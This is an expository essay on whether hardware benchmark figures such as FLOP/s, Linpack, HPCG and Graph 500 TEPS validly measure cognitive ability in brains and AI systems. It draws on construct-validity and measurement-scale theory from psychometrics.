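# Construct validity problems when hardware benchmarks are used to measure cognition

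## What FLOP/s and TEPS measure in a computer

Engineers compare computers using benchmarks, which are standard programs that measure a machine's speed. People now also use such measurements in arguments about natural and artificial minds. Some researchers count the signals that pass between brain cells each second and convert the total into a score on a supercomputer benchmark. Others infer what an AI model can do from the amount of arithmetic used to train it. Legislators also attach legal duties to models whose training exceeds a set amount of arithmetic.

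In each case, a hardware measurement stands in for something harder to observe. Whether it can do so is a question of construct validity, the psychologists' term for how well evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of an attribute that nobody can observe directly. A milder version of the question comes up within computing, where a benchmark score stands in for the speed of the programs that people bought the machine to run.

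### Arithmetic and precision

A floating-point number is a set of significant digits multiplied by a power of some base, as in scientific notation. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on two such numbers. A count of FLOP is an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a rate. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train. The same training computation would take ten seconds on a machine running at 10^18 FLOP/s and almost three hours on one running at 10^15 FLOP/s.

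The precision of a floating-point number is the number of bits it takes up. A 64-bit number carries about sixteen significant decimal digits and a 16-bit number about three, while an 8-bit format has at most 256 possible values. Shorter numbers need less memory and less circuitry, so a chip can process more of them each second. Supercomputer users have traditionally assumed 64 bits, but AI developers can use fewer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes a move in AI training from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers in the late 2010s, and more recently towards 8-bit numbers.

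A computer's FLOP/s rating depends heavily on the length of the numbers it works with. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, reaches 1.809 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is 10^18 FLOP/s) with 64-bit numbers. It reaches 16.7 exaflop/s, 9.2 times as much, on HPL-MxP, a test that lets a machine do most of the calculation with shorter numbers and then refine the answer to 64-bit accuracy. The same chips would be faster still using only 8-bit numbers. The ratio between the HPL-MxP and 64-bit results also varies by machine. It is 3.6 for LineShine, the Chinese machine that leads the 64-bit ranking, and 24.4 for SoftBank's CHIE-4, so a machine's low-precision speed can't be calculated from its 64-bit rating alone.

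A FLOP/s figure on its own can therefore be badly misleading. Eadline (2023), in *ExaFLOPS; You Keep Using That Word*, puzzled over a report that China had 197 exaflop/s of computing power when the list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers totalled 5.24. Addison Snell, an industry analyst, suggested to him that the larger figure might be based on lower precision and probably included commercial data centres whose owners never submit results to the list.

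Eadline also objects to ratings calculated by adding up the specifications of a computer's parts. LineShine illustrates the difference between such a rating and a test result. Cozma (2026), in *TOP500 at ISC’26*, reports a quoted speed of 60.3 teraflop/s (60.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s) at 64 bits for the machine's LX2 processor. The processor has 304 cores running at 1.55 billion clock ticks a second, so this speed equals 128 operations per core per tick. LineShine has 45,360 of these processors, which gives it a theoretical peak of about 2.74 exaflop/s that no program can exceed in 64-bit arithmetic. In a test, it reached 2.198 exaflop/s, about 80 percent of the peak. Pilz and colleagues rate AI supercomputers by theoretical peak, mostly at 16 bits, because lists of test results depend on voluntary submissions and miss too many machines.

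### The Linpack test

LineShine was tested with High Performance Linpack, usually called HPL or Linpack. The Top 500 list, published twice a year since 1993, ranks machines by their HPL results, and LineShine was still first in November (TOP500, 2026).

Linpack is a program that solves a large set of simultaneous linear equations. The operator chooses the number of equations, n, usually as large as memory allows. The program fills an n-by-n table with random coefficients, so every equation involves every unknown. It eliminates the unknowns one by one until one equation with one unknown remains, then works back to find the others. Finally, it puts the solution into the original equations to check that the error is tiny. The score is a fixed operation count for that n, two-thirds of n³ plus a much smaller term, divided by the time taken. For 20 million equations, the count is about 5.3 × 10^21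 FLOP, which would take El Capitan 49 minutes at its rated speed.

The table holds n² numbers, but the number of operations grows with n³. With 20 million equations, there are about 13 million operations for every number in the table. A processor can fetch a block of numbers once and calculate with it for a long time, so moving data adds almost nothing to the running time. This is why a well-built machine gets so close to its theoretical peak on Linpack, and it is also the underlying reason for the complaints about the test.

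### The Graph 500 test

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points (vertices) joined by links (edges), such as people and their friendships. TEPS, traversed edges per second, measures how fast a computer follows the links of a very large graph. *Graph 500 Benchmarks 1 (“Search”) and 2 (“Shortest Path”)* (Bader, Berry and colleagues, 2010) sets out the procedure.

Before the clock starts, a generator produces a list of edges. The operator sets one parameter, the scale s, and the graph has 2^s vertices and sixteen times as many edges, so the average vertex has 32 links. The generator gives some vertices far more links than others, then shuffles the vertex labels and the order of the list so that neighbours in the graph are no longer neighbours in memory. The machine then builds the graph by converting the list into whatever data structure its programmers prefer. The operator reports the time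 for this step separately, and it does not affect the TEPS score.

The program now picks 64 vertices at random as search keys, each with at least one link to another vertex. From each key it runs a breadth-first search, visiting the key's neighbours, then their unvisited neighbours, and so on until none remain. For each vertex it records a parent, the vertex from which the search reached it. Programmers may not run several searches at once or pass information from one to the next. After each search, with the clock stopped, a checker confirms that the parents form a tree without loops, that the tree covers everything connected to the key, and that each of its links exists in the original graph. It also confirms that no link in the graph joins vertices whose depths in the tree differ by more than one.

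For a single search the score is

TEPS = m / t

where m is the number of edges in the part of the graph that the search reached and t is the time in seconds. The headline figure is the harmonic mean of the 64 results, the right average for rates over equal amounts of work. If one search covers 100 edges in one second and another covers 100 in three, the ordinary average of the two rates is 67, but the machine has covered 200 edges in four seconds, and the harmonic mean is 50. The current version of the benchmark also has a shortest-path problem with a TEPS score of its own.

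A breadth-first search consists mostly of memory lookups and uses no floating-point arithmetic. The machine often has to wait for one lookup to return before it can determine the address of the next. The TEPS score therefore depends on memory and on the network between processors, and hardly at all on the floating-point circuits that Linpack uses heavily.

A TEPS score also depends heavily on software. The edge count m is a property of the graph, so a program that avoids inspecting most of the edges still gets credit for all of them. Fugaku, a supercomputer in Kobe, Japan, scored 102,955 billion TEPS on the 2022 Graph 500 list. On the June 2025 list it scored 204,068 billion, on a graph four times the size and with slightly fewer nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine). Fixstars' *Supercomputer “Fugaku” Achieves World No. 1 in Graph500* lists the techniques behind its performance,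 including compressing the graph data, cutting redundant searches and removing vertices that don't affect the result.

A TEPS score depends on the program and how much of the machine is used, as well as on the hardware. *The cost of TEPS*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that in the benchmark's early years two leading machines, Sequoia and Mira, raised their scores after an earlier test, and that a third, Tianhe-2, had used only 6 percent of its cores. Treating the score as a property of hardware therefore assumes that programmers did about equally well on every machine.

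On the November 2025 list, a cluster of 8,192 NVIDIA H100 chips took first place with 410 trillion TEPS. Its graph had 35 trillion edges, so a search took less than a tenth of a second. NVIDIA called the score a measure of how fast a system can "think" and associate scattered pieces of information. The test procedure does not support the word "think", because the machine labels each vertex of a random graph with the vertex from which the search reached it, and a checker confirms the labels. NVIDIA also claims that the result reflects memory bandwidth and networking, and the test does provide good evidence about those.

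### The dispute over Linpack

Computer scientists devised Graph 500 because they thought Linpack was a poor guide to a growing share of the work that supercomputers do. Its organisers said that existing benchmarks gave no useful information about how well a machine suits data-intensive programs. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* reports that Richard Murphy of Sandia National Laboratories, who led the Graph 500 effort, said computers had become far better at calculating than at moving data, and were in some sense less powerful as a result. It also quotes John Gustafson, then at Intel, as saying that vendors had made 64-bit arithmetic so fast that it was "almost completely irrelevant at predicting performance for the full range of applications". Carlsmith writes that if any machine is short of memory or communication, its arithmetic units will be "some combination of useless and inefficiently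 idle".

The High Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG) also uses floating-point arithmetic but solves different equations. Each unknown depends only on its immediate neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, as in many physical simulations, so a row of the table has at most 27 nonzero entries. The program starts with a guess and repeatedly improves it. It does only about one multiplication and one addition for each coefficient it fetches, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for memory. HPCG (2025) presents the benchmark as a complement to Linpack, and TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) prints the two scores side by side. The June 2026 results for five machines, with mixed-precision scores where TOP500 gave them, were as follows.

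| Machine | Linpack, 64-bit (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP, mixed precision (exaflop/s) | HPCG (exaflop/s) | HPCG as a share of Linpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 0.0220 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 0.0174 | 1.0% |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 0.0141 | 1.0% |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 0.0056 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku | 0.442 | – | 0.0160 | 3.6% |

Even the best machines lose about 99 percent of their Linpack speed when data movement limits them. Linpack would still rank machines correctly if they all lost the same share, and three of the five nearly do. But El Capitan is four times as fast as Fugaku on Linpack and only 9 percent faster on HPCG, and Aurora is slower on HPCG than HPC7, an Italian system with little more than half of Aurora's Linpack score. RIKEN's *Results of the World Supercomputer Rankings for “Fugaku” (November 2025)* (2025) reports that Fugaku ranked seventh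 on Linpack, eighth on HPL-MxP, and second on both HPCG and Graph 500.

Linpack's defenders value it mostly for reasons other than prediction. Eadline values it because it yields a speed that a machine has actually achieved, because results exist for everything from a Raspberry Pi to the largest supercomputers, and because a run exercises the whole system, so the test fails if any node does. This is consistent with what Gustafson said, since a test can be a good check that a machine works even if it poorly predicts how fast the machine will run a given program.

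Disagreement between benchmarks doesn't show which one better predicts performance on other programs. HPCG and Graph 500 are also artificial programs, and a buyer who wants to know how a machine will handle a weather model has to run the weather model. Gustafson argued for Graph 500 partly on the grounds that vendors would work harder on communication if they had to compete on it. That is a sensible reason to publish a ranking, but it isn't evidence that the ranking predicts how machines will perform on other programs.

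### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The brain has no arithmetic units and cannot run either test, so rating it in these terms has to start from its anatomy. A neuron is a cell that sends and receives signals. Its main signal is the spike, or action potential, a brief electrical pulse that travels along an output fibre called the axon. The axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where an arriving spike usually releases chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to spike. AI Impacts estimates that the human brain has around 10^11 neurons and between 1.8 × 10^14 and 3.2 × 10^14 synapses, or 3,600 to 6,400 connections per neuron on average, counting both incoming and outgoing ones. It uses an average firing rate of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. Neurons and synapses can be drawn as the vertices and edges of a graph, and AI Impacts based its estimate of the brain's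 speed in TEPS on this resemblance.

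## What it takes for a number to measure a mental ability

Researchers can calculate a TEPS figure for the brain because a network of neurons resembles a graph. They need a further argument to connect that figure with how well the brain thinks. Psychologists have long needed such arguments, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly and compare it with a test score. They have produced five main accounts of what the argument must contain, and these lead to different conclusions about hardware numbers.

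These criteria can be used to test the claim that a system's FLOP/s measures its cognitive ability. If a data centre operator installs a better language model on the same machines, the system solves harder problems, but its FLOP/s rating stays the same. If the operator instead moves the old model to machines twice as fast, the rating doubles, and the system gives the same answers in about half the time.

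### Constructs and the laws around them

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association set out to decide what test publishers should investigate before releasing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, by committee members Cronbach and Meehl (1955), established construct validity as a subject. They contrast it with criterion validity, which is how well a score predicts an independent outcome that matters to the tester. For example, an employer might ask applicants to arrange blocks in order to predict how well they will do the job. If the scores correlate with the quality of the applicants' later work, the employer needs no further validation to use the test for hiring.

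Saying what a score measures takes more evidence than using it to make a prediction. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam (a correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). The test can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation. But if the tester says it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can answer that it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. Other findings can help decide between these interpretations. The test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class and career aims are negligible, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

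Cronbach and Meehl call the web of relations behind such reasoning a nomological network. It is a set of laws, often only statistical, that connect a construct to things people can observe and to other constructs. The construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, so learning more about anxiety means learning more of the laws that involve it. When a prediction from the network fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the design of the experiment, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

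The thermometer is a favourite example of successful measurement. People first judged heat by touch, and they adopted mercury because its expansion roughly agreed with what they felt. Mercury gave more regular results than touch did, and the kinetic theory of heat eventually explained why. Physicists now treat the temperature of the sun and of the air in a room as the same kind of quantity, although they measure the two in entirely different ways, because the theory ties both procedures to the same thing. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to put brains and computers on a common scale, but they would need a comparable theory of thought, connecting operations per second to memory, learning and reasoning in both kinds of system, and nobody has one.

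Another of Cronbach and Meehl's examples is close to the case of computing power. An experimenter can define an animal's hunger as the number of hours since it last ate. A theorist who thinks of hunger as the body's need for food will reject this definition because it ignores how much energy the animal has used since then. Hours without food help to make an animal hungry, much as computing power helps to make a system capable, but many other factors matter in both cases. The hours still have a place in the network around hunger, and with a good enough theory of exercise, body size and digestion, a researcher might calculate hunger from them fairly well. Cronbach and Meehl's account therefore doesn't rule out FLOP/s in principle. The claim fails for now because its supporters have no such network, and because one easily checked relation, the effect of installing a better model, goes against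 it.

Cronbach and Meehl also want testers to state how far a score reflects the construct, which is more informative than declaring a test valid. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two scores have in common. Suppose that creativity, as the tester defines it, is independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16 percent of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is unrelated to creativity. If the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for some creativity, then creativity accounts for perhaps 36 percent or more of the variation, up to a limit of 84 percent. To make the same estimate for FLOP/s, a researcher would need separate measurements of cognitive ability in a wide range of systems.

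### Agreement between unlike methods

Two measurements can agree because they share a method, even if they measure different traits. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, point out that every test combines a trait with a method, and that both affect the scores. They reprint results from a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another's character and also took a word-association test meant to reveal the same traits. The ratings for courtesy correlated 0.74 with the ratings for honesty, but only 0.13 with the word-association scores for courtesy. The children's ratings probably reflected their general opinion of a classmate more than the classmate's courtesy.

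Campbell and Fiske ask for two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between measures of the same trait that use methods as different as possible. They treat agreement between very similar methods as evidence only of reliability. Discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement with measures of other traits. To collect both, a researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and tabulates all the correlations.

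A test can fail as a measure of one ability by correlating too strongly with a measure of another. In 1936 R. L. Thorndike examined a test of social intelligence whose parts included memory for names and faces, sense of humour and recognition of mental states. Those three parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, while each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the corresponding part of a test of general mental alertness. The data gave no evidence of a separate social intelligence.

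Agreement among hardware ratings is weak evidence that they measure cognition. A theoretical peak, a Linpack result and a mixed-precision result all come from counting arithmetic operations on the same chips, so even perfect agreement among them would show only reliability. Convergent evidence would require FLOP/s to correlate with a very different kind of measure, such as scores on reasoning problems. Discriminant evidence would require FLOP/s to correlate less with things that are clearly not intelligence, such as a machine's price and electricity use. FLOP/s would very probably fail that test, because bigger machines cost more and use more electricity whatever programs they run.

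Cognitive ability belongs to a machine and its program together, while a FLOP/s rating describes the machine. The supercomputer El Capitan has a Linpack score, but it has no reasoning score until somebody installs a program that can attempt reasoning problems, and that score would change with the program.

### What a score leaves out and lets in

Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service argued that all evidence about a score's meaning belongs to a single inquiry. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he treats a test's content, its correlations with outcomes and the effects of using it as aspects of construct validity. He uses "score" broadly to cover observed regularities in groups, institutions and objects as well as in people, so a hardware rating counts as a score.

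Messick describes two ways a score can mismeasure a construct and thinks both occur in every assessment. In construct underrepresentation, the score fails to cover important parts of the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores differ because of something other than the construct. For example, a history exam written in difficult prose gives poor readers lower marks than their knowledge of history warrants, and a reading test gives inflated marks to pupils who already know the passage.

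FLOP/s badly underrepresents mental ability because it measures the speed of arithmetic and leaves out memory size, the speed at which data moves and everything a model has learned. It also includes irrelevant variance. El Capitan's rating rises ninefold when a test allows lower-precision numbers, although this doesn't make the machine more intelligent.

TEPS has a similar weakness, like that of tests pupils can be coached for. Cronbach and Meehl recall a rule that if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the score, the rise in the score is genuine, but if it improves only the score, the test is a poor measure. Fugaku's TEPS score roughly doubled without extra hardware. If TEPS measured general ability, Fugaku would have become about twice as able, but some of the techniques behind its performance are useful for little besides searching graphs.

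### From a score to a decision

Messick's account is controversial mainly because it includes the consequences of using a test. Harm counts against validity when it comes from underrepresentation or irrelevant variance, but harm alone doesn't make a use invalid. An accurate test can reveal differences that people would rather not see, and how to respond to them is a matter of social policy. Suppose a law places duties on the developer of any model whose training takes more than a set amount of arithmetic. A developer with wasteful code might exceed the limit with a weak model, while a more skilful competitor stays under it with a dangerous one. Messick would treat both results as evidence about the validity of the number.

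Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, starts from the intended use of a score. He asks the tester to write out every inference between a performance and the decision based on it, and then to support each one. More ambitious claims need more support, and the argument is only as strong as its weakest inference. One of Kane's examples is a test that assigns students to remedial algebra or to calculus. The tester scores a student's answers, generalises from that mark to how the student would do on other questions of the same kind, and extrapolates from such questions to success in the calculus course. A decision rule then sets the mark a student needs for a place in calculus.

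The early steps are well supported for FLOP/s, because Linpack checks its own solution and a machine that does well on one run will do well on the next. Generalisation to other kinds of equations is already doubtful, as the HPCG results show, and the extrapolation from solving equations to reasoning has no support. Kane's approach does allow a smaller claim, that El Capitan can solve 20 million simultaneous equations in under an hour. This is useful to know, and the Linpack result comes close to proving it.

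Kane attaches validity to a particular interpretation, so on his account FLOP/s can't be called valid or invalid in general. *The argument-based approach to validity* (Hawkins, Sawatzky and colleagues, 2026) makes the same case about health questionnaires, which people can answer differently in different settings.

Well-supported claims can also fail to combine into a valid argument. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives the example of companies that sold legal research tools as free of invented answers because the tools looked up real documents. A later evaluation found invented material in more than 17 percent of queries. Reynolds warns especially about combining studies that share a noun and little else. "Compute" is one such noun. One study might show that models with more training compute do better on exams, while another might estimate how many operations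 the brain performs each second. Using both to predict when AI will match the brain requires justifying a connection between the total computation used to train a model and the rate at which a brain operates.

### Whether the ability produces the score

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives the most recent of the five accounts. On this account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions for air temperature, because air temperature exists and a rise in it causes the mercury column to rise.

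FLOP/s doesn't measure a model's mental ability, because the ability has no effect on the rating. A machine's rating depends on how many processors it has, how fast they run and how many bits they use for each number, and none of these depends on the ability of the model running on it. Computing power does affect ability, since more of it allows developers to train larger models on more text and allows a finished model to do more work on each answer. A company with an impressive model may well raise the money for more chips, but the extra computing power then goes to a successor rather than to the model whose ability attracted the money.

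For Borsboom and colleagues, a closer correlation would not make FLOP/s a measure of mental ability. They write that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size", and on their account even an accurate estimate of ability from FLOP/s would be a calculation from a cause, not a measurement. Other accounts differ. A successful theory of how arithmetic produces thought could persuade Cronbach and Meehl that FLOP/s yields an estimate of ability, and suitable correlations could satisfy Campbell and Fiske. Kane and Messick would want to know how the estimate would be used.

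Part of the disagreement is about what "validity" means. *Whose consensus is it anyway?*, a commentary on the history of the concept, distinguishes two meanings. In the first, validity is a fact about whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. In the second, now the official definition among testing specialists, it is a judgement about whether an interpretation of the score is justified, and that interpretation need not involve measurement. Hood's *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism* (2009) draws a similar contrast, treating Borsboom's validity as a property of instruments and Messick's as a property of inferences.

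Borsboom's first condition, that the attribute exists, is hard to apply to language models. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, doubts that anyone can yet say what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than behave in ways that look like it. Researchers studying the inner workings of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge. Freiesleben sees the opposite weakness in Kane and Messick, who explain how to defend a conclusion about reasoning but offer little help in deciding what reasoning is.

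Freiesleben concludes that researchers should return to Cronbach and Meehl and build the network before the test, and suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used map of human abilities. Its lowest level consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism. Broad capabilities such as reasoning are weighted combinations of these tasks, and a general factor at the top accounts for the correlations among the capabilities. Researchers would write a test for each task, give all the tests to many models, and check whether reasoning scores rise with working memory and are unrelated to emotional intelligence, as the theory predicts for people. If the pattern does not appear, they would have to revise the tests or the theory, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first.

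A practical advantage is that a language model can take any number of tests, whereas psychologists can seldom put the same volunteers through dozens. The weakness is that a theory of human abilities may not fit models. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that some models reason very well but have very poor working memory, a combination that is unexpected under the theory. The defence is that people will understand the word "reasoning" as they do when speaking of one another, so technical definitions should stay close to that use. That is a good reason to keep the word's ordinary meaning, but it doesn't make the human pattern of correlations any more likely to hold in a machine. Reynolds adds that even a well-supported finding about reasoning doesn't establish how a product built on the model will perform at work.

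Computing power would be relevant to only a small part of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of mental abilities. The theory includes processing speed as a broad ability, and faster machines make a model answer sooner. But measuring reasoning requires evidence of how a system handles sequences and syllogisms, which no hardware rating provides.

### Measure, predictor, cause and bound

People who cite a hardware number in an argument about minds often don't make clear how they think the number relates to a mental ability. The four main possible relations each need different evidence. The table uses "measure" in Borsboom's causal sense because that makes the contrast between them clearest.

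| Relation | Everyday example | The same claim about computing power | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | A thermometer reading and the warmth of a room | The number varies because the system's ability varies | Ability changes and the number does not |
| Predictor | School grades and success at university | Systems with higher numbers tend to be more able | No correlation among the systems in question |
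| Cause | Years of schooling and vocabulary | Adding computing power raises ability, other things being equal | Someone adds computing power alone and ability stays the same |
| Bound | Fuel in a tank and the distance a car can travel | No system below a certain number can reach a certain ability | A single system that does so |

Changing a measurement alone does not change the thing it measures. Holding a match to a thermometer raises the reading but leaves the room as cold as before. If a school gives every pupil top marks, nobody becomes better prepared for university, and the marks stop predicting who will do well there. By contrast, an extra year of schooling does teach most pupils some new words, and another ten litres of petrol increases how far a car can go, even if nobody drives it.

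One number can have several of these relations to an ability at once. Years of schooling both affect and predict vocabulary, but they predict it partly because children who are good with words tend to stay in school longer. The correlation therefore exaggerates how much an extra year would improve a given child's vocabulary. The same caution applies to computing power, since the developers who can afford the most of it may also have the best engineers and data.

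Computing power sets a firm limit on how fast a machine can run a fixed program, because the machine can't finish before it has done all the operations. The claim that no system below a certain FLOP/s could think as well as a person is much bolder, because it covers every program that anyone might write. It requires knowing how little arithmetic the most efficient of those programs would need, just as working out how far a car can go on 40 litres of fuel requires knowing how efficient its engine is. Even a system above the minimum might do nothing of interest.

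### Deciding with a predictor

People who rely on hardware numbers have a good reply to most of these criticisms: they never needed a measure of mental ability. Insurers charge young drivers more because young drivers have more accidents, even though a date of birth doesn't measure recklessness. Similarly, a regulator with time to examine only a few AI models could choose them using a number that is easy to obtain, available early and correlated with dangerous abilities, even if it measured none of those abilities.

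Validity theory supports this reply. The employer in Cronbach and Meehl's example may keep using the blocks. Messick accepts that difficult prose spoils an exam as a measure of historical knowledge but doesn't make it worse at predicting performance in a job that requires both history and reading. Cizek (2016), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, goes further and argues that theorists have held back their own field by using "validity" to mean both support for a score's meaning and support for its use. If the two are kept separate, training compute could fail as a measure of capability and still be a defensible way to decide which models to inspect.

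But anyone who defends a number as a predictor needs an outcome to check it against. The employer can see how the new workers perform. For AI capabilities, the outcome is usually a score on another test, whose validity researchers also dispute. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar case, in which a psychologist checks a test of compulsive rigidity against a psychiatrist's opinion. The psychiatrist had called one easy-going patient rigid partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter, so there is no reason to treat that opinion as the standard for judging the test.

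A predictor is also less reliable the more a new case differs from the old ones. Cronbach and Meehl observe that a counsellor often has to forecast behaviour in situations where nobody has tried the test, and must then rely on a theory of the construct. Similarly, without a theory, there are no grounds for expecting a correlation found among language models to hold for a human brain or a machine of a wholly new design.

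A test can predict outcomes well and still miss part of the ability it is meant to measure. Beckmann, Birney and Sternberg (2024) argue in *A Novel Approach to Measuring an Old Construct* that intelligence tests predict grades and careers so well that psychologists have been discouraged from asking whether the tests capture intelligence as they define it. Definitions going back to 1914 emphasise adapting to new problems, but conventional test items seldom require people to abandon a familiar way of thinking. The scores therefore underrepresent that part of the construct, and their predictive success hides the gap. Computing power could mislead people in the same way. If it predicts exam scores well, people may come to trust it as a guide to what AI systems can do, including on tasks that no exam has tested.

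## When a ratio between two scores means something

People who use computing power to predict ability often want to know how much ability it predicts. If a developer trains a new model with ten times the compute of the last one, is the new model ten times as capable? Did this tenfold increase improve ability as much as the previous one did? Anyone can calculate answers from test scores, but the answers may depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

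### Four kinds of scale

In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether human sensation can be measured, without reaching agreement. One member held that a law relating sensations to physical stimuli is meaningless until someone explains what it means to add sensations. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are four kinds of measurement, which differ in how far the numbers can be changed without losing information. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, applies these four types to AI and supplies the AI examples below.

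| Scale | Permitted change | Everyday example | Example in AI | What survives the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any relabelling that keeps different things apart | Numbers on football shirts | Type of neural network | Whether two things are the same |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Places on a leaderboard | Which is higher |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive number, add a constant | Temperature in Celsius | Ability score from an item response model | How one gap compares with another |
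| Ratio | Multiply by a positive number | Length | Training time, energy use | How many times larger one is |

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, turned this idea into a test. A numerical statement is meaningful if no permitted change of scale affects whether it is true. Suppose yesterday's highest temperature was 100 degrees Fahrenheit and today's is 110. Today's figure is 1.10 times yesterday's, but in Celsius the figures are 37.8 and 43.3, and the ratio is 1.15. The statement that today is 1.10 times as hot is therefore true on one scale and false on the other, and nothing about the weather makes either scale more correct. The ratio between two temperature differences, however, does not depend on the scale. If the temperature goes from 60 to 79 to 99 degrees Fahrenheit over three days, the first rise is 0.95 times the second, whether measured in Fahrenheit or Celsius.

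"Meaningless" is a technical term here. A claim about the ratio of two temperatures is clear if it specifies Fahrenheit, but the ratio depends partly on where the Fahrenheit scale places zero.

"Ten times the compute" is a meaningful ratio because zero FLOP means no arithmetic at all, and the ratio stays the same whether people count single operations or billions of them, provided that both counts are at the same precision. FLOP/s and TEPS meet the same conditions, so the ratio between a supercomputer's FLOP/s and TEPS ratings is also meaningful, but this is no reason to expect the same ratio in a brain.

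Saying that one system is "ten times as capable" as another is meaningless if capability scores only rank systems. A researcher who knows only that model C beats model B and model B beats model A could score A, B and C as 1, 2 and 3, or equally well as 1, 10 and 100. Model C would be three times as capable as model A on the first scoring and a hundred times on the second. Perrier points out that one system can beat another at some tasks and lose at others, in which case no single scale of capability can even rank them.

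More controversially, Stevens also used the scale types to decide which statistics researchers may calculate. Under his rules, an average requires at least an interval scale, but he conceded that averaging ordinal scores often gives useful results. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to statistical software that relies on the typology despite decades of criticism. The test of meaningfulness doesn't depend on those rules, because a researcher can calculate any statistic and then check whether the conclusion still holds after a change of scale.

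### Which step was bigger?

In this invented example, a developer trains three models, using compute C, 10C and 100C, and gives them the same exam. The odds are the number of right answers per wrong answer, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Training compute | Accuracy | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 10C | 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 100C | 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

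The first tenfold increase in compute adds 40 percentage points and the second adds only 9, so extra compute seems to be losing its effect. In log-odds, the first adds 2.20 and the second adds 2.40, so the effect seems to be growing slightly. Both calculations are correct, and both scales rank the models in the same order.

Accuracy has a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that one model answered 1.8 times as many questions correctly as another. That doesn't mean it has 1.8 times the ability, because accuracy has a ceiling. A model that scores 90 percent can gain only ten more points, however much it improves. Log-odds have no such ceiling, but that alone doesn't make them the right scale for ability.

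Sometimes a practical purpose determines how to compare scores, but "capability in general" has no such purpose. If a user pays for each correct answer, the difference in percentage points matters. If a job consists of ten such questions and one mistake ruins it, the three models finish about 0.1, 35 and 90 percent of jobs (assuming that mistakes are independent), so the second increase in compute is worth more than the first.

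Kearns (2025) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that different ways of scoring the same benchmarks have led to conflicting accounts of whether some abilities are "emergent", meaning that they appear suddenly as models grow.

### Equal steps from item response models

One reply is that researchers can discover the right scale from the pattern of answers. Item response models try to do this by estimating an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question. In the simplest, the Rasch model,

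log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty

If the model fits, the gap between two test-takers in log-odds is the same on every question, but the gap in percentage points depends on how hard the question is. If one AI system is 2.20 log-odds units more able than another, it will score 90 percent on questions where the weaker one scores 50, but about 99 percent where the weaker one scores 90. A good fit would therefore be a reason to prefer log-odds, and to say that the second step in the invented example was slightly bigger.

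A scale can have equal steps without having a true zero. *The Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks, is one scale of this general kind. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) builds another, with the capability of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o set to 0. On that scale, no model can be ten times as capable as GPT-4o, and weaker models have negative capability.

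Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, shows how to get ratios from the Rasch model. Replacing each ability and difficulty by its exponential gives an equivalent model in which the odds of a correct answer equal ability divided by difficulty. "Ten times as capable" would then mean having ten times the odds of success on every question. Researchers can check this claim, but it is only one definition of the phrase, and the original model, which subtracts difficulty from ability, fits the data equally well.

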